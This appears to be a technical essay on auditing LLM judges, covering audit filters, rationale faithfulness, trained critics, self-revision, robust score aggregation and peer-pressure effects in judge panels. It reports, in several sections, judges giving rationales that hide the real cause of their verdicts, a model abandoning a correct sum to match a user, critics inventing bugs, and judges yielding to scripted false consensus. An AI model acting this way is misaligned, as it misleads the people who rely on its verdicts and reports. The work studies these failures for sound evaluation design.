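An auditor that reviews only the answers a judge failed can raise the score but never lower it, because it never sees the answers the judge wrongly passed. Many developers would start with the failures, because a wrongly failed answer draws complaints. Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers and fails 200, but 80 of the passed answers are wrong and 150 of the failed answers are right. A perfect auditor that reviews only the failures will raise the score from 80% to 95%, although the true figure is 87%.

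Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, ran both kinds of audit on the same data. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A text-matching program marked their answers against a reference, but a model judge would raise the same problem. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed 874 answers that the program had failed and accepted 78.4% of them. Because the pilot covered only failed answers, it could not detect any that the program had wrongly passed.

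Pall then had phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model, review all 4,128 answers on three of the four question types, including those the program had passed. It rejected between 2.8% and 13.5% of the passed answers, depending on which model had written them, and the rate was highest for Llama 3.3 70B's answers. When phi4-mini could only change fails to passes, Llama scored 98.0% and tied for first place. When it could also change passes to fails, Llama scored about 88.6% and came tenth.

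Whether Llama deserved tenth place is less certain. Pall adjudicated 238 of the reviewed answers, including 174 on which phi4-mini and Gemini disagreed, and sided with phi4-mini on only 43.1% of those 174. All 238 must have been failed answers, because Gemini had reviewed no others. So the full audit revealed possible wrong approvals, but nobody checked how many of phi4-mini's objections to passed answers were justified.

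### What a filter keeps and what it discards

The most direct test of auditors as filters is the April 2025 study by Li and colleagues (not the group that tested 32 judges). GPT-4o-mini first judged 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench's four subjects and was right on 216 (61.7%).

The auditors scored each judgment on seven criteria (accuracy, logical soundness, completeness, fairness, relevance, clarity and impact), and the system kept only judgments with a weighted score above 4.5 out of 5. GPT-4 expanded a short human draft into the full rubric and set the weights. The paper describes a system of three auditors, but its best result came from two, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the system kept only judgments that both scored above 4.5, precision was 77.3%.

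Li and colleagues do not report how many judgments remained. But for several single auditors, only one set of whole numbers fits the published percentages for the four subjects and the total, and the table shows those counts. The short rubric has one sentence on each criterion, and the long one has several.

| Auditor and rubric | Judgments kept, of 350 | Precision | Wrong ones discarded, of 134 | Right ones discarded, of 216 |
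|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, short | 185 | 68.6% | 76 | 89 |
| GPT-4o, short | 236 | 65.7% | 53 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, short | 293 | 64.5% | 30 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, long | 201 | 70.1% | 74 | 75 |

All four auditors discarded a larger share of the wrong verdicts than of the right ones, so each raised precision. But they also discarded many right verdicts. Claude, whose audit gave the highest precision, discarded about one right verdict for every wrong one. If the system had reversed the verdicts Claude flagged instead of discarding them, and every reversal of a wrong verdict had produced the right one, 215 verdicts would have been right, one fewer than without an audit.

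Precision alone also ranks the auditors misleadingly. Llama has the lowest precision in the table because it flagged only 57 judgments, but it is the only auditor whose flags were right more often than wrong. A researcher could compare the auditors fairly by adjusting each one's threshold until all of them kept the same number of judgments.

With two auditors, the counts can be worked out for only some subjects. When the system averaged the scores from GPT-4o-mini and Claude, it kept 37 of the 98 reasoning judgments, and 26 of those were right. Each auditor alone had kept 48, of which 30 were right for GPT-4o-mini and 32 for Claude. Using both therefore removed more wrong judgments, but also more right ones. In mathematics, the averaged scores removed only two of the 12 wrong judgments and seven of the 44 right ones, so precision hardly changed.

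The 77.3% figure also matches an average of the precision in the four subjects, weighted by how many questions each subject had before filtering. It is not the share of all surviving judgments that were right. The 85.7% precision in coding could come from as few as seven surviving judgments, six of them right, but it is weighted as if it covered all 42. The researchers had also chosen the two auditors for their performance on these same 350 judgments, which would favour the pair.

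Letting the auditors discuss their assessments did not help. Precision was 72.6% when they read one another's assessments before scoring and 65.4% when another model summarized their views. Adding a third auditor lowered precision slightly, as did assigning roles such as critic and expert. Li and colleagues suggest that the auditors' opinions converged during discussion and that independent opinions would have been more useful on hard problems. Discussion also doubled the number of calls.

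The format of the auditor's reply mattered more than any of this. Models rarely call a plausible argument wrong, but they readily take a point off its score. When the rubric asked only for "correct" or "wrong", Claude approved 341 of the 350 judgments, and six of the nine it rejected were right. When it had to score seven criteria and a judgment needed more than 4.5 to pass, it rejected 149.

### A stronger auditor or self-review

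The clearest evidence for using a stronger auditor comes from a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which was right on 50.3% of the same pairs, about the same as guessing. Precision rose only to 51.8% when Llama reviewed its own judgments with a one-sentence rubric, but to 67.8% when GPT-4o was the auditor.

When Llama reviewed its own 350 judgments, it approved 340. The ten it rejected were all wrong, but it missed the other 164 errors. GPT-4o objected much more often. Of the 154 judgments about knowledge questions, it kept at most 112, while Llama kept 151. GPT-4o also had a more detailed rubric, so the 16-point difference reflects both a stronger model and better instructions.

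For the better judge, GPT-4o-mini, a stronger auditor had no clear advantage. Self-review with the one-sentence rubric reached 68.9%, above GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B with either scoring rubric. Only Claude with the long rubric did better. Li and colleagues think a model may review its own verdicts well on knowledge questions because it draws on the same knowledge. The table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-4o-mini was the strictest of the three auditors that used the one-sentence rubric, and strictness tends to raise precision.

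The study also omits a useful comparison, in which Claude judges the 350 pairs itself and the system keeps only the verdicts where Claude and GPT-4o-mini agree. If that kept as many verdicts with the same precision, the rationale and the seven criteria would have added nothing.

### Whether the rationale deserves an audit

An auditor that reads a judge's rationale can catch false statements in it, such as a miscounted step in a proof, whether or not they influenced the verdict. The auditor can also try to work out why the judge decided as it did, but this use has much weaker support and requires the rationale to be faithful, meaning that it gives the judge's real reasons.

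In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed five small open judges two summaries of the same document. In most tests, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so neither deserved to win. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed a summary to a language model or an older program. When they revealed the true labels after showing false ones, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. The summaries had not changed, so a rationale that discussed only their quality would have hidden the cause.

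The explanations also changed when the verdict did not. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite), their average distance from the explanations written without labels was about 0.75 to 0.81. These figures are hard to take literally, because by the paper's formula they would mean that two explanations of the same summaries were nearly opposite. A more concrete measure is how often an explanation used language that fitted the false label, which was roughly 43% of cases for Mistral 7B and 10% or fewer for three of the other judges.

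Making the judge collect its evidence first worked better. The judge wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then had to base its scores on those notes alone. With this method, revealing the true labels changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts, and judges called 82% to 94% of the equal pairs a tie, which they had almost never done before. Naming the criteria without making the judge commit to evidence first was less effective. When one summary contained padding, explanations followed that cue more often if the criteria were named than if the judge was simply asked for a verdict. An auditor may therefore get a better rationale from a judge that commits to quotations than from one that only fills in a form. However, the study has no confidence intervals, and larger judges may behave differently.

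With recordings, researchers can change one physical property and check whether a judge's rationale mentions it. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge speech quality. Judges preferred a clip that was six decibels louder but otherwise identical 57.8% of the time, counting ties as half. The rationales examined from one of these judges, UniSRM, never contained words such as "loud" or "quiet". Judges also preferred wordier versions of a sentence 71% of the time, but their rationales discussed naturalness and prosody, and at most a few percent mentioned the richer content.

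Huo and colleagues searched for particular words, so they could have missed a cue that a judge described in other terms. The loudness effect was also small. If volume changes only a minority of verdicts, most rationales can omit it and still be accurate, but a developer who read a thousand of them would never suspect that volume mattered. To find such a cause, the auditor has to change the input and run the judge again.

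A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) planted defects in 32 programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow. The altered programs still ran but produced false physics, for example because of a reversed sign. Gemini 2.5 Flash often recognized that a program was invalid but gave the wrong explanation. With a large reasoning budget, it missed every real defect in 31% of its correct rejections, and 21% of the explanations contained a false statement about the code. It tended to notice that the numbers were going wrong but attribute the problem to a part of the program that was correct.

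The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash identified at least one real defect in every correct rejection, and only 3% to 5% of its explanations contained a false claim. Results from older models may therefore overstate how often current judges are right by accident. A language model graded these explanations, so the exact rates depend on that model's accuracy.

A well-presented rationale can also look better than the verdict it supports. *DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026) tested judges of AI-written television drama. A detailed rubric that required quotations and locations did not make the judge more accurate at predicting human preferences (53.8%, compared with 55.3% without a rubric). Yet outside readers found the judge's explanations reasonable in 30 of 32 cases and well supported in 29. An auditor that rewards clarity and completeness, as two of the seven criteria on JudgeBench do, may also be rewarding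 good presentation.

### Trained critics

A critic names specific errors in a piece of work, so developers can use one to audit a judge's approvals. In the best-known early experiments, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models based on GPT-4 to criticize code, partly by having people insert bugs and describe them (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's criticism to a human's in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in training data that human reviewers had rated flawless, which an audit of only rejected work would miss.

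Those critics also reported bugs that did not exist, much as the critic in Google DeepMind's debate training bluffed when its arbiter was weak. Human reviewers working with a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

Newer critics can run the work they are checking. Berman and colleagues let their models execute each simulation up to six times or analyse its output before giving a final verdict. This raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash with a large reasoning budget gained only 1.9 points, as it was already right 93% of the time from reading the code. Running the code did not always help the weaker model. When misleading comments described a different physical process, it recognized only 25% of the valid programs even after running them, and it reversed some verdicts that had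 been right.

### When correction destroys right answers

A system can return the criticism of a flagged judgment to the model and ask for a revision instead of discarding the judgment. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, tested this on models that were solving problems rather than judging answers. Their auditor, usually GPT-4o, was "blind", meaning it had no answer key. It checked whether the model's reasoning supported its conclusion.

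In the first experiment, each model solved 500 school mathematics problems after a user had confidently suggested a wrong answer. These suggestions lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 96.2% to 90.2%. In one case, the model correctly added 20 and 25 to get 45, then answered 50 to match the user. The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and the model changed its answer to 45. After such audits, Llama's accuracy was 96.6%.

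This is a favourable case for an auditor, because the right answer was often already in the reasoning. The criticism in that example also included an instruction not to prioritise outside hints, which may account for some of the recovery. A gentler version of the audit lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 95.4% to 94.4%, while the firm version raised it to 98.0%. Chang and Geng attribute this to tone, but in their example the gentle audit repeated the user's wrong number and suggested a reason for it, and the model then invented a fee to make the sum fit.

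The second experiment used questions about cause and effect, each with a trap such as a hidden common cause. The strongest version of the audit named the type of trap and required the model to draw a diagram of causes before answering.

| Model | Accuracy before the audit | Change after revision (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.2% | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.7% | +9.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.9% | +0.9 |
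| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.6% | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | −2.2 |

The two models with the most errors to correct gained the most, and the most accurate one got worse, as expected from the arithmetic of overturning verdicts. GPT-4o is a special case, though, because it was in effect auditing itself. The paper's explanation is instead that forceful criticism harms weaker models. A separate comparison of tone gives this some support, since firm criticism made GPT-3.5 abandon 14.8 percentage points more of its right answers than polite criticism did, without correcting more of its wrong ones. But GPT-3.5 was not the least accurate model on these questions, so its tendency to yield to criticism may matter more than its ability.

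The auditor detected 77% to 91% of errors, but roughly half of those remained after revision. Models also abandoned 21% to 32% of their right answers. These rates are hard to reconcile with the table, since they would give GPT-4o a gain of about nine points and the table shows a loss of two. The sample size is also unclear. The paper reports 1,000 cases, but every figure in the table corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 226. If 226 is correct, the margins of error are about twice as wide as the printed ones, and the small changes cannot be distinguished from chance.

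On 51 causal questions, no version of the audit helped any model. The reasoning was orderly and supported the conclusion, but both contained the same mistake. An auditor that checks only for consistency will approve such reasoning. A judge would make an equivalent mistake if it justified picking an answer by stating that longer answers are more helpful and correctly noting that the answer was the longer one.

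A developer who wants a judge to revise its verdicts can protect more of the correct ones by keeping the original verdict unless the judge identifies a specific error that someone can check. Without this rule, a judge that yields to pressure will change correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

### Who audits the auditor

A model that audits a judge seems to need auditing too, and a third model added to check it would have the same problem. The choice of model can also reverse a result. In the study by Chang and Geng, criticism had a measured net effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 30 answers gained when GPT-4o was the judge, but 11 lost when GPT-5.2 judged the same responses. A developer needs a standard that does not depend on a model's opinion to settle such questions.

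Planted errors can be used to test an auditing model because the person who inserted them knows where they are. *DramaGrow* shows why the test should also include unaltered copies. Zhang and Su inserted contradictions into 35 scripts, such as a character acting on a secret nobody had revealed. One model then checked the altered scripts and the originals, using three sets of instructions. It caught 66.7% of the defects without a rubric, 65.7% with a plain one and 67.6% with a detailed one. The detailed rubric also raised false alarms on 13.3% of the clean scripts, compared with 5.7% without a rubric. If 5% of real scripts had such defects, about 38% of the flags would be right without a rubric and 21% with the detailed one.

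Planted errors can also test whether the auditor has found the right fault. When Zhang and Su gave full credit only if the judge identified the affected episode, the detection rate without a rubric fell from 66.7% to 61.0%. The same requirement would have exposed many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's lucky rejections in the simulation study. A reliable auditor must score well on planted errors, but a good score isn't enough to establish reliability, because planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones.

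Using an answer key avoids that weakness, because the auditor is tested on mistakes a real judge made. The 350 JudgeBench judgments are a test of this kind. Such a test can measure both the auditor's detection rate and its false-alarm rate, as long as researchers publish the counts. It only works for tasks with checkable answers, and an auditor that does well on mathematics may do badly on essays.

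For other tasks, people have to check a sample. They agree fairly well on whether an answer is right. In Pall's study, two independent adjudicators reviewed 62 disputed answers, and their agreement with each other and with Pall had kappas of 0.65 to 0.74. People agree far less on whether reasoning is faithful to the evidence. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) had ten people rate 30 items in Korean and three people rate 200 in English, and the kappa was at most 0.018, hardly better than chance. This may be partly due to the measure, because Fleiss' kappa counts ratings one point apart as complete disagreement. Still, agreement this low makes human ratings of faithfulness a poor standard for testing models that audit rationales.

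Shin uses a narrower task. A model splits each response into single claims, and the system checks each claim against the evidence provided. A person doing a spot check could work the same way. It is easier to check whether the second answer contains a date the judge says it lacks than to decide whether the judge's reasoning was sound.

The sample should include judgments the auditor approved as well as those it flagged, for the same reason that a judge's approvals need auditing. It also has to be reasonably large. If a person checks 100 randomly chosen approvals and finds no errors, the true error rate among approvals could still be about 3%, or about 300 mistakes in a benchmark with 10,000 approved judgments.

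## Experiments that introduce a bias or a faulty judge

Researchers can plant errors in a piece of work to test whether an auditor finds them. They can also introduce a fault into the judging itself, either by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, or by replacing one judge's score with a faulty one. They then measure how much the final result changes.

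An experiment that changes an irrelevant detail needs no answer key, because the usual measure is the consistency rate, the share of items on which the judge's verdict stays the same.

A test of a judge's bias has to keep the rated answer the same, which is easy to overlook when models influence one another. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), models revised their answers after reading other people's supposed views. Six judges then rated each revised answer with and without those views visible. Showing the views changed the ratings, in opposite directions for different judges. A study that only compared ratings before and after a discussion could not have separated changes in the answers from changes in the judging.

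### What a critic does to a judge's consistency

Ma and colleagues tested discussion and auditing on 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from CALM-Alignment, a collection with human preference labels. They made four changes, one at a time: swapping the answers, padding the second answer, adding a statement that most people preferred one answer, and telling the models to reason step by step first. The last change is a doubtful test of bias, because reasoning first may change a verdict for a good reason.

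In each of the three rounds of the discussion tests, a judge scored both answers, a critic responded, and the judge could revise its scores. Every model saw the changed prompt. After one round, consistency was lower in all 72 combinations of judge, critic, dataset and change. The drop averaged about 8 points, and was largest for step-by-step reasoning (11 points) and smallest for the claim about majority opinion (4 points). The table shows consistency on MT-Bench when the answers swapped places.

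| Judge | Critic | Judge alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.642 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | Same model | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Same model | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
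| GPT-4o-mini | Critic without position bias | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.831 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Critic without position bias | 0.814 | 0.802 | 0.821 |

With ordinary critics, almost all the harm came in the first round, and the average hardly changed afterwards. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge and critic may come to agree. The first round is also when the judge first hears an outside objection, while later rounds mostly continue the same argument.

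The critic's prompt encouraged disagreement and required at least two critical points about each earlier evaluation, so a judge received objections even when it was right. The study had no control in which the critic could agree, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from discussion and how much from this instruction. The instruction alone does not explain the drop, because every critic received it, yet one judge's drop ranged from 1.8 points with Llama as the critic to 17.8 with DeepSeek-V3.

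Lower consistency need not mean more bias, either. Suppose a critic makes the judge reverse a random share q of its verdicts, regardless of the order of the answers. With two possible verdicts and independent reversals in the two runs, a consistency rate of c becomes

½ + (c − ½)(1 − 2q)²

If c is 0.772, reversing 10% of verdicts at random lowers it to 0.674, and reversing 21% lowers it to 0.59, about the worst result in the table. Discussion could therefore have made the verdicts more erratic without increasing the influence of position. To distinguish the two effects, a researcher could run each discussion twice with a trivial difference in wording and measure how often the verdict changes.

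Consistency also differs from accuracy. In the formula, a critic that caused every verdict to be reversed (q = 1) would leave consistency at 0.772 but make every correct verdict wrong. Ma and colleagues report how often verdicts changed, but not whether they agreed less with the human labels after debate.

The critic without position bias used PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers makes no difference. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini became more consistent than it was alone, likely because the critic preferred the same answer in both runs and so pulled the judge towards it each time. But on CALM-Alignment, Llama's consistency after three rounds was 0.788, still below the 0.823 it achieved alone. PINE also removes only position bias, so a PINE critic could still favour long answers.

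### Auditors that select or rewrite

In the auditing tests, an auditor received judgments from two to four models in shuffled order and either selected the best one or wrote its own verdict. Its consistency, averaged over the four changes, was only 1.4 points below that of a single judge. The loss came mainly from auditors given two judgments. Auditors given three or four did not differ significantly from a single judge.

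Rewriting's measured advantage over selecting averaged 0.4 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.076), although the paper's introduction describes rewriting as reducing bias more substantially. That claim is plausible, since only rewriting can avoid a bias that every judgment shares. The advantage was larger in the best individual results for rewriting. With GPT-4o-mini auditing four judgments on CALM-Alignment, position consistency was 0.854 for rewriting, 0.831 for selecting, and 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini judging alone.

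Adding a PINE judgment did little to help auditors. When GPT-4o-mini audited all four ordinary judgments on MT-Bench, adding a fifth from PINE lowered position consistency from 0.823 to 0.804 when selecting and from 0.819 to 0.817 when rewriting. Auditors selected PINE's judgment less often than they would have by chance. PINE ran on Qwen 1.5, an older model that may have explained its verdicts less convincingly.

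These results favour auditing over discussion, but the comparison is uneven. Nobody told the judges in the auditor's pool to disagree with one another, and the auditor read up to four opinions while the discussing judge had one critic. A plain vote among the same judgments would have shown whether the auditor contributed anything.

### When one score is badly wrong

A panel can also contain a judge that occasionally fails outright. *RoPoLL*, a study from Amazon Web Services, represents this with a contamination model, a standard tool for data that contain some arbitrary errors. On each item, judge i gives a sound score with probability 1 − αᵢ and a faulty one with probability αᵢ. Sound scores scatter around the true score y and are right on average. Faulty scores can be anything, with mean μᵢ. The expected error of a mean over N judges is then

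(1/N) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y)

If one judge in a panel of five fails on 10% of items, its faulty scores would have to average 50 points too high to raise the panel's expected mean by one point. In a panel of ten, they would have to average 100 points too high. If scores have no upper limit, a large enough fault can still shift the mean by any amount, so adding sound judges cannot guarantee a small error.

However, most evaluations use a fixed scale, and a program can reject any score outside it. On a scale from 1 to 5, one judge can shift a five-judge mean by at most 0.8 points and a ten-judge mean by at most 0.4. A larger panel therefore reduces the effect of one faulty judge, but not if the number of faulty judges grows with the panel.

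The most common fault the researchers counted was an unreadable reply, which their program recorded as zero. Across 13 judges, 0.6% of replies were unreadable on HelpSteer 2, a dataset of human-rated answers, and 3.4% on the multilingual HelpSteer 3. For the smallest judge, Gemma 4B, 33% of its HelpSteer 3 replies were unreadable. The following made-up scores show how a mean and a median respond to such a fault and to a shared bias.

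| Situation | Five scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, all judges sound | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Program records the last score as 0 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Program misreads the last score as 50 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 50 | 13.0 | 4 |
| Wordy answer worth 3, two judges reward length | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Wordy answer worth 3, three judges reward length | 3, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 4.2 | 5 |

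In the last row, the median is further from the truth than the mean because it contains the majority's full error. This failure is realistic because judges' errors are correlated, and no rule that follows the majority can correct it.

A minority of faulty judges can change a panel's median score. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses the median of five judges to rate harm in medical chatbots' answers, wrongly states that up to two unreliable judges leave the result equal to the median of the other three. If the sound scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two faulty judges both give 0.9, the median rises from 0.2 to 0.4. It stays within the range of the sound scores, but it could still cross a threshold for calling an answer harmful. The system would also have recorded an unreadable reply from a judge as zero harm, though none occurred in the reported runs. Leaving out that judge's score is safer.

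### Protecting a panel that scores several qualities

When judges score several qualities, taking a separate median for each can miss an implausible combination of scores. *RoPoLL* instead uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' score vectors. For a single quality, this is the ordinary median.

Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 out of 5 for both accuracy and clarity. Two sound judges give (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a faulty one gives (0, 5). The mean is (1.67, 3.33), which is 1.18 points from the deserved scores. Taking the median for each criterion separately gives (2, 3), which is 0.71 away. The geometric median is about (2.21, 2.79), which is 0.41 away. A computer finds it by starting from the mean and repeatedly taking a weighted average, with each judge weighted by one over its distance from the current estimate, until the estimate settles. The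 faulty judge's scores are far from the estimate, so they get less weight.

This rule has a guarantee. If a share α of the judges is faulty and all the others are within distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within

r(1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of the truth, wherever the faulty scores lie. With one faulty judge in five, the limit is 1.03r, and with two it is 1.34r. Once half of the judges are faulty, there is no limit.

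The experiments used panels of three judges drawn from 13 open models with 4 to 675 billion parameters. The researchers replaced each judge's score for an item with a faulty one at rates of up to 50%, then measured the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. When faulty scores could fall far outside the scale, the mean's error on HelpSteer 2 reached about 4,951 at a fault rate of 40%, compared with 9.2 for the geometric median. Both results are useless because the errors are larger than the entire scale, which runs from 0 to 4. At that fault rate, at least two of the three judges are faulty on 35% of items, which is enough to make the geometric median unreliable too. A simple range check would have caught these particular faults.

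A more relevant test kept the faulty scores within the scale but set the score for each quality at random to the lowest or highest value. At a fault rate of 30%, a panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean, while Mistral Large 3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55. That comparison favours the panel, because a single judge's faulty scores are not offset by scores from other judges, and 30% is about 50 times the average rate of unreadable replies on this dataset.

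The choice of rule mattered much less when the faulty scores were all zeros or reversed the true ones. With no added faults, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. Under ordinary random noise, the mean was slightly better. The geometric median therefore protects against occasional failures while adding little error. It does not address shared bias, because the theory assumes that sound judges are right on average.

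### How right judges yield to wrong peers

In open discussion, a faulty judge can change other judges' verdicts, whereas averaging rules assume that it affects only its own score. The question-answering experiments by Wynn and colleagues include a natural test, because some groups differ only in one weaker member. The table shows the majority vote's accuracy before and after discussion.

| Group of three | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
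|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| 3 Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 2 Llama 3.1 8B, 1 Mistral 7B | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

Replacing one Llama with the weaker Mistral roughly doubled the loss from discussion on all three tests, even though the two remaining Llamas could outvote it. The two GPT-4o-mini models lost much less. Each test had only 100 questions, repeated five times, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

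Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member of the group agreed with it. Some models kept a right answer in the first round but gave it up in the second. A lone answer is often wrong, so a model that cannot tell who is right can reasonably yield, but it then learns little from the discussion except how many others chose each answer. The prompt also told models to use the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer, which may have encouraged changes. When Wynn and colleagues promised the models a reward for correct answers, changes from right to wrong did not become significantly rarer and in many cases became more common.

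A direct test with judges shows the same weakness more starkly. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six small and medium-sized open models label content as safe or unsafe. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading a message from six fictional reviewers. In one version all six reviewers gave the wrong label, and in the control they all abstained. The table shows how often the models called safe content unsafe.

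| What the judges saw | Average judge | Majority vote of six |
|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six abstentions | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six wrong verdicts | 87.5% | 100% |

The panel did worse than its average member, as Condorcet's formula predicts when judges are usually wrong. If five judges flag every item and the sixth flags a quarter of them, the average flag rate is 87.5%, but the majority flags every item. The control was needed because asking again after six abstentions raised the average judge's false-alarm rate by 20 points before anyone had made a false claim. A comparison with the judges' original verdicts would therefore have exaggerated the effect of peer pressure.

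When told that content was unsafe, the judges adopted the claim 75% of the time, but when told it was safe, they did so only 17% of the time, so the panel's rate of missing harmful content rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Among newer models, GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 8% to 20% of the items it had first judged safe, and GPT-5.4-mini on 12% to 58%, depending on the dataset. Telling one susceptible model to think independently restored 44% of its changed verdicts.

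These messages were scripted. In a real discussion a judge might defend the right label, though a group of identical judges may lack such a dissenter. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports strong self-preference when six copies of GPT-3.5 discussed MT-Bench answers for seven rounds.

### Where each design is fragile

Independent panels are better than the other designs at keeping one judge's fault from affecting the rest, because no judge reads another's verdict. Anything that all the judges see, such as a misleading statement in the item they are judging, can still mislead them all. In open discussion, a fault can also spread from one judge to the others. Hu and Qu suggest keeping judges' contexts separate or giving less weight to votes that change sharply after judges see shared material.

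Advocacy and auditing usually depend on one model for the final verdict. If each model were independently wrong on 5% of items, a majority of three judges would be wrong on 0.7%, but a single arbiter or auditor that gives the final verdict would be wrong on 5%. None of these experiments replaced the arbiter or auditor with a faulty one, so its share of the risk is still unmeasured.

Rhetoric can also sway human arbiters. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. Rhetorical changes to one side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers applied the changes to both true and false accusations. None of the four types of change had a significant effect by itself.

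The result probably overstates the effect of typical rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had already moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the opposing speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to expose the tactic, and the case for debate depends on the opponent having that chance.

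A model that reads an entire discussion may react to the participants' opinions as well as to the answer. Guerra and colleagues recommend that auditors compare ratings made with and without the discussion and check them against answers of known quality. Their judges gave known-correct answers one of the top two ratings 97.5% of the time when they had a reference answer, and 73.3% of the time when they didn't.

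Developers can also add a bias deliberately to find verdicts that change easily. In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) had models choose between conflicting answers to competition mathematics problems, then asked again in a way that made the chosen answer look less popular. The models changed 59.8% of their wrong choices and 19.1% of their right ones, a gap of 40.7 points. Repeating the question without the added bias produced a gap of 32.5 points, so most of the effect did not depend on the bias.

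If 60 of 100 choices were right, the popularity test would change about 24 wrong choices and 11 right ones. About 75% of the 65 unchanged choices would be right.

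## Comparisons of the designs at matched cost

Most studies compare a panel, a debate or an audit with one call to a single judge. All three designs cost more, so these studies don't show whether the money would have been better spent on a stronger judge or on five runs of the same judge. A matched-cost comparison gives every design the same budget in calls, dollars or tokens (the word fragments providers charge for).

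### What each design costs

A single judge makes one call per item, and a panel of k judges makes k. Advocacy takes 2R + 1 calls when two advocates argue for R rounds before an arbiter. Auditing a share q of the items brings the average to 1 + q calls per item.

Counting calls understates the compute a debate uses, because later calls re-read the transcript. Suppose two advocates write simultaneously for three rounds. Each reads the two opening arguments in the second round and all four earlier arguments in the third, which makes 12 readings. The arbiter then reads all six arguments, bringing the total to 18. For R rounds the total is 2R² readings, so doubling the number of rounds quadruples the reading.

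In the table's example, an item has 1,000 tokens, every argument or rationale has 200, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. The third column shows the number of calls that must run one after another.

| Design | Calls | Consecutive steps | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost (one judge = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 |
| Panel of three | 3 | 1 | 3,000 | 600 | 3 |
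| Panel of seven | 7 | 1 | 7,000 | 1,400 | 7 |
| Advocacy, three rounds | 7 | 4 | 10,600 | 1,400 | 8.8 |
| Audit of 20% of items | 1.2 | 1 or 2 | 1,240 | 240 | 1.2 |

The debate costs about a quarter more than a seven-judge panel here, and would cost four times as much if each argument had 1,000 tokens. But the debate needs fewer calls to check for position bias by judging every pair in both orders. It needs eight, compared with 14 for the panel, because the arbiter can read the same transcript twice.

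Waiting time depends on how many calls must run one after another. If every call takes four seconds, a panel of any size answers in about four seconds, provided the developer has enough computing capacity to run its calls in parallel. The debate takes 16 seconds, or 28 if the advocates speak in turn. An audit need not add any delay if the developer can act on its results later.

Prices per token differ so much between models that they can outweigh differences in how many tokens the designs use. The panel of three small models that Verga and colleagues tested in 2024 cost less than a single GPT-4 Turbo judge, while D3 used 5.5 times as many tokens as a single judge running on the same model.

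### A vote of three that gained almost nothing

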